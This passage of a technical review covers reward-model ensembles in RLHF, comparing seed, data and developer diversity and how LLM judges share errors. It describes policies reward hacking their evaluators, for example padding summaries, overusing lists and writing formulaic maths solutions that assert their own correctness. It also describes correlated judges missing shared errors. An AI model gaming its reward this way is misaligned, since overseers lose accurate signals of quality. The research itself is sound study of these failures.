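Suppose one reward model gives answers A and B scores of 2 and 1, and another gives them −1 and 0.5. B has the higher mean (0.75 against 0.5) and the higher minimum (0.5 against −1). Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores doesn't change its preferences, and B still has the higher mean, but the minimum is now 2 for A and 1 for B, so taking the minimum favours A. The second model's scores are now both larger than the first's, so that model has no effect on the minimum. The shift also distorts a variance penalty, which now penalises B more than A because the two models' scores are further apart for B.

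Eisenstein and colleagues penalised such offsets by 0.01 times the squared sum of the two scores in a comparison. Scores of 1.5 and −1.5 incur no penalty, while 11.5 and 8.5, which express the same preference, incur one of 4. The models for factual consistency did not need this correction, because they learned from labels on single examples rather than from comparisons.

### Gains from different seeds

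Eisenstein and colleagues compared finetune ensembles, whose five members share one pretraining run, with pretrain ensembles, whose five members each come from a separate pretraining run. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the output chosen using the members' mean score beat an output of the policy before optimisation. A larger reward model, T5-XXL, judged the outputs.

| Task | Size | One reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
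|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Base | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| | Large | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| | XL | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Assistant answers, best of 32 | Base | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| | Large | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| | XL | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Both kinds of ensemble improved on a single model in every row, and the pretrain ensemble always improved more. On the Reddit summaries, changing only the fine-tuning seed gave about 40% of the improvement from changing the pretraining seed. On assistant answers, it gave between about 50% and 70%.

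A single larger model was often about as good as an ensemble. On Reddit summaries, an ensemble of five large models from different pretraining runs, with 3.85 billion weights in total, reached 85.0%, while one XL model with 3 billion weights reached 85.3%. On assistant answers, the ensemble did slightly better, at 79.2% against 77.9%.

The rule for combining scores made little difference. The mean was usually at or near the top, although the more cautious rules did slightly better on Reddit summaries at the base size. Coste and colleagues' results were more favourable to cautious rules. One likely reason is that they searched through 12,500 answers rather than 64, which gave more chances to find one that a single member badly overrates.

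T5-XXL may make some of the same errors as the models it evaluated, because it was trained on the same preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data, to compare outputs at the XL size. In best-of-$n$ sampling, PaLM 2 also rated outputs chosen with single reward models significantly worse than those chosen with ensembles on both tasks. Its ratings confirmed the advantage of pretrain over finetune ensembles on Reddit summaries, but the difference on assistant answers was not significant.

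In reinforcement learning, the ensembles delayed overoptimisation but did not always prevent it. The next table gives T5-XXL's average score for the Reddit policies at KL penalty weights of 0.03 and 0.01. The lower weight let the policy move further from its starting point.

| Size of reward models | One reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.46, then −1.78 | −0.46, then −1.31 | −0.34, then −0.82 |
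| Large | 1.51, then 1.43 | 1.66, then 1.56 | 1.85, then 2.04 |
| XL | 1.59, then 1.73 | 2.09, then 2.36 | 2.00, then 2.37 |

With base-size reward models, more optimisation made the summaries worse in all three cases. At the large size, it still helped with the pretrain ensemble but hurt with the other two. At the XL size, T5-XXL's ratings had not started to fall in any case. PaLM 2's ratings were less favourable, and its win rates fell as some policies moved further from their starting point. This suggests that a judge trained on the same preferences as the reward models, as T5-XXL was, can miss some of the harm from further optimisation.

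On the factuality task, ensembles gave only small improvements in reinforcement learning, and the two kinds of ensemble were almost equally good. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that a policy could get high scores from every reward model on this task simply by writing very short summaries. A short summary makes few claims, so it has few chances to contradict the article. If all five members reward the same strategy, the differences between their seeds don't help.

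### Two changes in one pretraining seed

The members of each pretrain ensemble in this experiment differed in both seed and training data. The pretraining seed set each copy's initial weights and its sample of the corpus, and no copy got through the whole corpus, so the five learned from different text. The advantage of pretrain ensembles therefore does not show that different initial weights alone are enough.

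Separating the two effects would require more pretraining runs, some with the same text and different initial weights, others with the same initial weights and different text. In Kim and colleagues' language models, changing only the initial weights or only the text order gave most of the benefit of ensembling, so the advantage might remain if all five copies were pretrained on the same text. But those models were scored on ordinary text, not as reward models under optimisation.

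The answer would matter to a developer who can't afford five full pretraining runs. If different text helps, the developer could pretrain one model most of the way and then continue training five copies, each on a different sample of text. This would work less well if the initial weights matter, and in either case members that share early training lose much of their spread.

### Reward hacks that all members share

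Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which policies differed dramatically, after reinforcement learning, from both the original policy and the preference data. They found five that the pretrain ensemble did not prevent. To study these, they used T5-large reward models, averaged the members' scores, and compared training against the ensemble with training against each member alone.

On the assistant task, the policy learned to answer with lists. Roughly 8% of answers in the preference data were lists, and the share was about the same among preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning, about 50% of the policy's answers were lists with three of the five individual reward models, and also with the ensemble.

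When a policy was trained against the ensemble to summarise Reddit posts, its summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. Annotators had preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, but even the summaries they preferred were far shorter than the policy's. On the factuality task, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, whether the policy was trained against the ensemble or any one of its members.

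Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that all members extrapolate in the same way. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers, but they underestimate it for answers far from the training data. Optimisation leads the policy to produce those distant answers.

A simple example shows how this can defeat even cautious rules. Suppose that slightly longer summaries are better, and five reward models have learned to add 0.008, 0.009, 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 points for each additional word. The models agree quite well, and they are right about summaries of ordinary length. For a summary with 100 superfluous words, the mean bonus is 1 point and the lowest is 0.8, so both rules reward the padding. Subtracting half the variance from the mean barely helps. The variance grows with the square of the number of extra words, so the score eventually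 falls, but only after the summary has 5,000 of them.

This account fits the length of the Reddit summaries well, since the data contained a weak preference that training then amplified. It fits the lists less well, because lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so there was no overall preference to extrapolate. Annotators may have liked lists in reply to certain questions, or the reward models may have picked up the association from the text they all trained on. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because all members shared the same preference data, corpus, training objective and architecture.

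The shared hacks probably also explain why Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion than Coste and colleagues. In the synthetic test, single reward models led to long, repetitive answers that the gold model scored poorly. Ensemble members differed on these errors, and the conservative ensembles avoided them. With human data, the labels also contained a slight preference that all members exaggerated, and nothing in their scores revealed the exaggeration.

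### Ten heads on one frozen network

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, tested a kind of ensemble that needs much less compute. They fine-tuned one reward model based on Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, then added nine more scoring heads and froze everything else. Each head was a single linear layer with 2,048 weights. The paper describes the ten reward models as independently trained, but they shared everything up to the final layer, including most of their training on preferences.

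The heads still disagreed considerably. On four sets of test prompts, the average variance of their scores for the preferred answer was above 4. To check that arbitrary offsets were not the only cause, Banerjee and colleagues computed the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, which cancels any constant added to both. These differences also varied substantially.

It is less clear that the variance measures what the data left uncertain. Linear heads on a frozen network tend towards the same solution if trained for long enough, but these were trained for only half a pass through the data, at a learning rate of 0.00001. The optimiser, AdamW, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 2,060 steps could move a weight by about 0.02 at most. Common initialisation schemes give a layer of this size starting weights of about that magnitude, so much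 of the disagreement may be left over from the random start.

Banerjee and colleagues then used the heads to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They trained 80 policies in the ordinary way, with the mean of the ten heads as the reward, and another 80 with a penalty that depended on the variance $\sigma^2$ between heads:

$$r(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

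The ordinary version uses 1 in place of $\sigma^2$. With $\sigma^2$, the penalty for making an answer more likely than it was at the start is larger when the heads disagree about it. A separate reward model with 8 billion weights served as the ground truth.

| | Ordinary penalty | Variance-dependent penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance of true reward between policies | 0.076 | 0.012 |
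| Share of policies worse than the starting model | 29% | 5% |

The difference in average reward was not statistically significant, but the results were much more consistent, and far fewer policies ended up worse than the starting model. This could help a developer who will train only one policy.

However, the heads' disagreement may not be the cause of this result. If their variance during training was similar to their variance on the test prompts, the variance-dependent penalty was on average at least four times as strong as the ordinary one. A stronger penalty keeps any policy closer to its starting point, which by itself makes the results more alike. A fixed penalty with the same average strength would be a fairer comparison.

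The experiment also trained no separately fine-tuned models, so it can't show how ten of them would compare with ten heads. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on another reward-model design, cites earlier work in which ensembles of LoRA adapters were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads. This is to be expected, because adapters let members represent an answer differently, while linear heads can differ only in how they weigh a shared representation.

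### Tests with newer models

Reward hacking still occurs with newer reward models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three reward models each chose from up to 405 answers to a prompt. The standard Bradley–Terry model scored its own choices higher than the other two scored theirs, but a separate gold model scored the Bradley–Terry choices lowest.

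Afrin and Shihab tested five existing evaluator models in best-of-$n$ sampling on school mathematics problems. They used every combination of the five, so the effect of ensemble size did not depend on which evaluators were in a small ensemble. They measured true quality by whether the final answer was correct, which avoided using another reward model as the judge.

Using all five evaluators instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The ensemble also overrated its choices less. But no other way of combining the scores was reliably better than the plain mean. Out of 120 test problems, choosing by the mean of all five scores gave a correct answer on 12 and choosing by the minimum on 13, compared with 9 for the best single evaluator.

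These numbers are small because the language model writing the answers was weak. Only 44 of the 120 problems had a correct answer among the 32 candidates, and even the ensemble failed to pick one for most of those 44. A stronger language model could give quite different results.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested an ensemble under reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B on the same kind of mathematics problem without showing it the correct answers. The reward was the log probability that a language model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With Qwen3-4B judging its own solutions, accuracy first rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer and including claims that it had to be correct.

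They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators by different developers: Qwen3-4B itself and frozen Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again late in training. Averaging logarithms is already a cautious rule, because one strong rejection lowers the reward sharply. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the reward is −1.16, compared with −0.11 if all four give 0.9. The policy must therefore have found wrong solutions that few of the evaluators strongly rejected.

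A small amount of outside information helped much more. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the correct answer with 10% of its questions, accuracy remained stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. This is consistent with the proof that a shared error cannot be detected from members' scores alone.

None of these newer tests isolates the effect of a seed. The evaluators used by Afrin and Shihab and by Rentschler and Roberts differed in much more than their random choices. Rentschler and Roberts also used general language models answering a question, rather than models trained on preferences. The ten heads used by Banerjee and colleagues differed in fewer ways than the members of an ordinary finetune ensemble do.

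The comparison between pretraining and fine-tuning seeds therefore still rests largely on T5 models from 2023 with at most 3 billion weights. There seems to be no well-known repeat with newer reward models, and in August 2026 Afrin and Shihab still cited the original experiment for the finding that diversity from pretraining helps more than diversity from fine-tuning. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained models, and Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi now include language models with several pretraining seeds per size. A researcher could fine-tune reward models from these without paying for pretraining. However, separating the effect of the initial weights from that of the pretraining text would still require runs in which only one of them changes.

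## Reward models trained on different preference data

A developer can train each reward model in an ensemble on a different resample of one preference dataset, or divide the data by source so that each model learns from different people. Models trained on resampled data disagree because there are too few comparisons, while models trained on different sources may disagree because the people have different preferences.

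### Resampled predictors for robots and games

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players using bootstrapped reward predictors, three by default. They drew ten times as many pairs of video clips as they needed and kept those on which the predictors disagreed most.

They tested the method by removing parts of it. One variant kept the three predictors but chose pairs at random, and another used a single predictor and random pairs. Gleave and Irving later counted that the full method learned from fewer labels in about three quarters of the tasks. But no variant trained all three predictors on the same comparisons, so we can't tell whether the bootstrap samples added anything beyond the differences in the predictors' random choices.

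Another variant collected all its comparisons at the start, while the agent was still playing badly. In Pong, this agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The variant still averaged predictors trained on different bootstrap samples, but every sample came from the same early clips, so resampling could not add information about later play. The normal method gets that information by collecting comparisons of new clips throughout training.

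### Training against one half and measuring with the other

In 2022, Bai and colleagues split their preference data into two parts and trained a reward model on each. They trained the policy against one reward model and evaluated it with the other.

Suppose training raises the first model's score for an answer by 3 points: 1 from a real improvement, 1 from an error that only the first model makes, and 1 from an error that both models make. The second model's score then rises by 2 points. The gap between the models reveals the first model's individual error, but the second model's rise is still twice the real improvement. A fall in the second model's score is a good reason to stop training, but a rise is weak evidence that the answers are getting better.

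The two models had the same pretraining data and the same source of comparisons, so they could easily share errors. This means they cannot serve as the two independent outside measures that Afrin and Shihab need to estimate a shared error.

### Disagreement as a guide to labelling summaries

Gleave and Irving tested whether an ensemble could reduce the number of human labels needed to train a reward model. They had 92,858 comparisons between machine-written summaries of Reddit posts, and limited each method to the human labels for 4,096 of them. At every step, the method drew 16 comparisons at random and selected one for training.

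All members started from one pretrained language model with 417 million weights, and each had its own new scoring layer and its own random half of the comparisons. The experiment compared four ways of picking:

- at random;
- by the pooled prediction, taking the comparison on which it was least confident;
- by the scores of one randomly chosen member, taking the comparison with the summary it rated highest;
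- by the variance between members' predictions, taking the comparison with the largest.

Over five runs, none of the three informed rules was significantly better than random choice. The result was the same when the reward models scored summaries of news articles instead of Reddit posts.

The uncertainty estimates could have been poor, or good estimates might not have helped with this dataset. To separate these explanations, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human verdicts and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on new labels drawn from those probabilities. This let them check whether an ensemble's members disagreed more on comparisons where its prediction was further from the truth.

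The rank correlation between variance and error rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving concluded that the estimates were poor and explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

However, even perfect estimates would not give a correlation of 1, because a prediction with a large expected error can still happen to be nearly right. Suppose each error comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the variances for two randomly chosen comparisons typically differ by a factor of about three. Exact estimates of the variances would then have a rank correlation of about 0.46 with the size of the errors. This maximum would be higher if the variances differed more. Nobody knows how much they differed here, so 0.36 could be far below the maximum or fairly close to it.

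It seems doubtful that an ensemble of thousands would work well enough, though Gleave and Irving suggest it might. If members' predictions follow a bell curve, a variance estimated from three members is typically off by 100% of its true value, but with 42 members the error falls to 22%. Adding more members would reduce this sampling error further, but wouldn't change what the variance measures.

They also trained ensembles in which every member saw all the data. The correlation tended to be higher when each member saw a random half, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped, and they report no significant difference. Requiring the intervals not to overlap is a strict test, because two independent and equally precise estimates differ significantly once they are about 2.8 standard errors apart, while their intervals overlap until they are 3.9 apart. The results are therefore compatible with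 a modest benefit from different data, although the number of members clearly mattered more.

Afrin and Shihab also tried selecting preference data by disagreement, in a pilot with three training seeds. The pilot was too small to show whether the method helps.

### Whether the shared pretrained model was to blame

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members of their ensemble were too alike because all of them came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs little data because it keeps most of what the pretrained model has learned, so members fine-tuned from the same model cannot differ much. They suggest pretraining several smaller models instead of one large one, but they did not train such an ensemble and so did not test this explanation.

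Christiano and colleagues' more favourable result seems to support this explanation, since their predictors did not start from a shared language model. But their labels also differed. In the experiments that removed parts of the method, they used artificial labels computed from the true reward, which avoided human inconsistency. Human judgements of summaries are much noisier. Even after training on the full dataset, Gleave and Irving's 417-million-parameter reward model agreed with people on only about 62% of the Reddit test comparisons. Choosing informative comparisons is harder when many judgements are nearly random.

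Eisenstein and colleagues provide better evidence that shared pretraining reduces diversity. Their reward models differed more under optimisation when they came from separate pretraining runs. But the study measured the quality of optimised answers, so it doesn't show that reduced diversity made the choice of labels fail. Coste and colleagues also got useful disagreement from ensemble members that shared all their pretraining.

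Gleave and Irving also mention that the comparisons may all have been about equally informative, which would make random choice hard to beat even with perfect uncertainty estimates. Repeating the experiment with separately pretrained members would test their other explanation, shared pretraining. If that explanation is right, the correlation between variance and error should rise. Choosing comparisons by variance should also beat choosing at random if shared pretraining was the only obstacle.

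### Equal data per member

Gleave and Irving gave ensemble members different data, but also less of it. A reward model trained on half the comparisons is usually less accurate, as were the networks trained with missing examples in the image-classification trials. A researcher could isolate the effect of different data by comparing members trained on different halves of the dataset with members that all train on the same half and differ only by seed.

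We can predict the result in a simple case. Suppose a reward model only estimates the share of people who prefer one answer to another. It averages the verdicts in its training data, and its seed adds an independent random error. With the full dataset, the verdicts contribute an error variance of 1, and the seed contributes another 1. With a random half, the verdicts contribute 2. If we draw two members' halves independently, the halves share half their examples, and the covariance of the members' errors is 1. The variance formula then gives the following results for five members.

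| Data for each member | Error variance of the ensemble | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| The same half, new seeds | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| A different random half, new seeds | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| All the data, new seeds | 1.2 | 0.8 |

If each member trains on half the data, giving members different halves works much better than giving them all the same half, because the ensemble as a whole sees more human judgments. But a developer who has the whole dataset gets the best predictions by training every member on all of it. When members train on different halves, their disagreement also reflects the limited number of judgments, so a developer who wants the ensemble mainly to flag uncertain predictions might accept slightly worse ones.

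Gleave and Irving compared the last two rows of this table. *RewardUQ* trained every member of an ensemble on the same comparisons, so it varied neither the amount of data nor its overlap between members. We can infer little about large networks from the calculation, because they do much more than average verdicts.

### Two policies that learn from separate problems

An experiment with policies instead of reward models comes closer to equal data per member. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, trained language models to solve mathematics problems without showing them the correct answers. In the simplest version, a policy writes several solutions to a problem and gets a reward for each one that reaches its most common answer. If the policy is confidently wrong, training makes it more confident in the wrong answer.

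Tan and colleagues trained two policies based on the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each policy generated eight solutions to every problem, and the reward for a solution depended on how common its answer was among all 16. They tested two ways of dividing the problems and solutions for training. With data sharding, each policy was trained on its own half of the problems, using both policies' solutions. With model sharding, both policies were trained on every problem, but each used only half of the solutions.

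With data sharding, each policy received half the problems with 16 solutions each, while in the other scheme each policy received all the problems with eight solutions each. Each policy therefore had the same number of solutions under both schemes before a further step selected among them. Tan and colleagues measured diversity as the accuracy of the pooled majority answer minus the average accuracy of the separate policies. Diversity was higher with data sharding, so separate problems made the policies' errors more complementary.

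The table gives results on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent. The last column is the share of problems for which at least one of eight solutions was correct.

| Training | Average accuracy | At least one of eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| One policy, rewarded by its own majority answer | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Best competing method without correct answers | 35.3 | 51.2 |
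| Two policies with data sharding | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| One policy, rewarded with correct answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

The two policies scored within 1.4 points of what training with correct answers achieved. Removing the ensemble hurt accuracy more than removing any other part of the method. But these results do not isolate the effect of separate problems, because the full method also adjusted the rewards by confidence and chose which solutions to train on.

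Tan and colleagues merged the weights of the two policies into one model, which was about as accurate or better, so the policies had probably not diverged very much. By comparison, when Vieira and colleagues averaged the weights of separately trained graph networks, performance generally got worse.

The policies also kept some shared errors. On problems where the pooled majority answer was wrong, the rewards used for training differed from the correct ones by an average of about 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale. The selection step had reduced this difference from about 0.66.

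### When people want different things

Members that learn from different populations can disagree even when each has learned its own data perfectly.

Imagine that 90% of people in one community prefer a long answer to a short one, and only 10% do in another. A developer trains two reward models, each of which estimates the share of people who prefer the long answer from $n$ verdicts. If each model learns from a different community, the expected variance between their predictions is

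$$0.16 + \frac{0.045}{n}.$$

If both models instead learn from separate samples of an even mixture of the two communities, the variance is $0.125/n$.

| Verdicts per model | Variance, one community each | Variance, same mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1645 | 0.0125 |
| 1,000 | 0.1600 | 0.0001 |

With a hundred times as many verdicts, the disagreement due to small samples almost vanishes in both ensembles, but the 0.16 that comes from the conflict between the communities remains.

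The usual split into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be misleading here. With plenty of data, the models trained on separate communities predict 0.9 and 0.1. Their high mutual information would normally indicate high epistemic uncertainty, although each model estimates its own community's preference almost exactly. The models trained on the mixture both predict 0.5, so the same disagreement between communities is treated as aleatoric uncertainty. To predict an individual's choice better, the developer would have to find out which community that person belongs to.

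If the developer knows who gave each verdict, they can separate conflict from ignorance by training several models per community on separate samples. Differences between models from the same community show how much the limited data matter, and any further difference between communities suggests a conflict. In the example, two models from the same community, trained on ten verdicts each, have an expected variance of only 0.0045, so the variance of 0.1645 between communities comes mostly from conflict.

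The distinction also affects how a developer should use the disagreement. Taking the lowest score is a sensible precaution if one member may have detected an error that the others missed. But if the members represent different groups, the same rule gives any group, however small, a veto. A variance penalty would push the policy away from every contested answer, even after millions of preference judgments. A rule that requests labels wherever members disagree would keep requesting them for questions on which people will never agree.

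### An ensemble fitted to the share of votes

Developers often don't know which judgments came from the same person, or how to group people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs only the share of annotators who preferred each answer. The method aims to build an ensemble of reward models that matches those shares. If 70% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, models with 70% of the total weight should score A higher.

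Let $p$ be the share of people who prefer the first answer in a comparison, and $\hat p$ the weight of the members that do. Halpern and colleagues call an ensemble $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-p)^2\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where the average runs over prompts and pairs of answers. They prove that the number of members needed grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. A simple version of the argument is to pick $k$ people at random and give each one a reward model that reproduces their preferences exactly. The share of these models that prefer the first answer has a variance of $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Eight such models would have an average squared error of at most about 0.03, however many people there are.

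This only proves that a good small ensemble exists. Halpern and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated one, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. In practice, they add one member at a time:

1. Train a reward model to match the vote shares.
2. For every comparison, calculate the residual $p-\hat p$, the part of the vote share that the current ensemble gets wrong.
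3. Train another reward model on these residuals, leaving the earlier models unchanged.
4. Choose new weights for all members to make the total error as small as possible, then return to step 2.

If 70% of people prefer A and the first model also ranks A higher, then $\hat p=1$ and the residual is −0.3. If each comparison appears in both orders in the training data, the next model's loss is smallest when it gives A a probability of 0.5 plus the residual, or 0.2, so it learns to rank B higher. Giving the first model a weight of 0.7 and the next a weight of 0.3 would match the vote exactly. If everybody preferred A instead, the residual would be zero and the loss would push the next model towards neither answer.

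All members start from the same fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B and are trained on the same comparisons. They differ because each member's training target depends on the errors of the members before it. This training makes members disagree where people disagreed, whereas disagreement in an ordinary seed ensemble arises by chance.

Halpern and colleagues trained eight members on each of four datasets.

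| Dataset | Comparisons | Average verdicts per comparison | Average share of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

The verdicts in PersonalLLM come from models, while the other three datasets have human annotators.

On new prompts, ensembles of two to four members matched the vote shares better than any single reward model that votes for one answer could. A single vote gives a share of either 0% or 100%, so even a model that always sides with the majority has a squared error of 0.09 when the true share is 70%. Improvement tapered off at around six members.

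However, a single reward model can also express a probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.85 points for A means that 70% of people should prefer it, so the model isn't wrong when the other 30% don't. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an ensemble predicts votes better than an ordinary reward model. The ensemble's advantage is that each member has its own complete ranking of answers. A developer can train a separate policy on each member, then show users several answers or let them choose a policy.

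Halpern and colleagues tested how distinct the members were by having each one rank 100 answers to each of 50 new prompts. They measured the similarity of two rankings with Kendall's tau, scaled so that 0 corresponds to random rankings and 1 to identical ones. They describe the members as distinct and qualitatively different. Members trained on the Reddit summaries were the most alike, perhaps because that dataset is small, covers a single task and has the largest majorities. Repeating the measurement on eight reseeded models would show how much of the variety could come from chance alone.

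Distinct ensemble members do not necessarily correspond to real groups of people. Suppose people split evenly between lists and prose in one comparison, and between short and long answers in another. Half of them may like short lists and the other half long prose, or half may like long lists and the other half short prose. The vote shares are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only these shares can distinguish them.

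Vote shares also reflect some ignorance about what the population prefers. If 70% of a population prefers an answer and four people vote, the observed share has a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. An ensemble fitted to such shares learns some disagreement that is due only to which four people answered. Asking more people about each comparison would remove that part and leave the real conflict within the population.

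## Observations of models built by different developers

Models from different developers usually differ in seed, training data and architecture. If the limits on diversity applied only to reseeding or resampling one developer's model, an ensemble of models from different developers should make nearly independent errors. Researchers can test this with existing models.

### Agreement on wrong answers

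Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used published answers from two leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer if models pick at random | Same wrong answer, measured |
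|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |

The rate of agreement expected by chance is lower on the Hugging Face leaderboard than on Helm because most of its questions have ten options rather than four. All pairs of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

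Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than the company. For two models from different companies, the fitted equation predicts 74% agreement if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong answer and two absurd ones. Weak models may pick any of the three, but strong models reject the absurd ones, so two strong models that are both wrong always agree. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, because accurate models would all give the same correct answer and it would count as a shared error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the first problem, which affects their measure because it treats all wrong answers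 alike.

Their measure also leaves out how often two models fail together. Two models could pick the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, whether they rarely fail on the same questions or always do, but an ensemble would gain much more if they rarely do.

### Agreement beyond what accuracy predicts

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that covers both kinds of similarity. They call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the probability that two models give the same answer if each draws one at random from its own predicted probabilities, averaged over all questions. For independent models, and questions with $k$ options, this would be

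$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1},$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. CAPA is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the models actually reach:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

For example, two independent models that are 60% accurate on four-option questions would agree 41% of the time. If they actually agree 66% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.42. Two models that are 80% accurate would agree 65% of the time by chance, so they need to agree on 80% of questions to reach the same $\kappa$.

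Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two collections of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy, both overall and within individual subjects. This supports the trend seen on the leaderboards, using a measure that also counts whether models fail on the same questions. But the formula for chance agreement assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, so a question with one especially popular wrong option can also raise CAPA. The models in both studies date from early 2025 or before, so the studies don't show whether the trend has continued.

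Models can also favour similar models when judging their answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). After they controlled for accuracy, all nine judges still favoured models more similar to themselves. A developer who uses another company's model to check an ensemble may therefore miss errors that the checker shares.

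### Nine judges worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the effective size of a panel of nine language models from seven developers, using four tests of 1,000 items each. On MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two hypotheses. The correct label in these three tests was the majority choice of 100 people. On RewardBench, the models chose the better of two answers to a prompt.

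| Test | Average correlation of errors | Effective size | Accuracy of the majority vote | Accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The effective size comes from the formula for correlated errors, with each error counted as 1 and each correct answer as 0. At the correlation measured on MNLI, adding more judges could not raise the effective size above about 2.6.

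The individual judges had an average accuracy of 67.5% on MNLI. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach about 75% by majority vote, which is better than the panel of nine did. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would be less than one.

The best judge clearly beat the panel on three of the four tests. But a developer needs correct labels to identify the best judge. Without them, the panel is a safer choice than a judge picked at random.

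Using judges from different developers did little to make their errors independent. The correlation between errors averaged 0.39 for judges from different developers and about 0.44 for judges from the same one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. The effective size fell to 1.93 when Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each developer, and to 1.94 when Kohli instead asked all nine judges to reason step by step before answering.

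Ambiguous items explain only a small part of the correlation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the effective size was still only 2.67. The models also shared a tendency to label pairs as contradictions when people did not, and such labels made up about half of the wrong labels on items that all nine judges missed. These may be real errors, or the models may apply a stricter standard of contradiction than the annotators did.

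Kohli estimates that panels of ten people have an effective size of 4.0 to 5.8. But the method favours people, because it draws each person's label at random from the 100 recorded for an item, and those same 100 labels determine the correct answer. If most annotators make the same mistake, it is scored as correct, and models that avoid it are scored as wrong.

### Sixteen models on a task without a right answer

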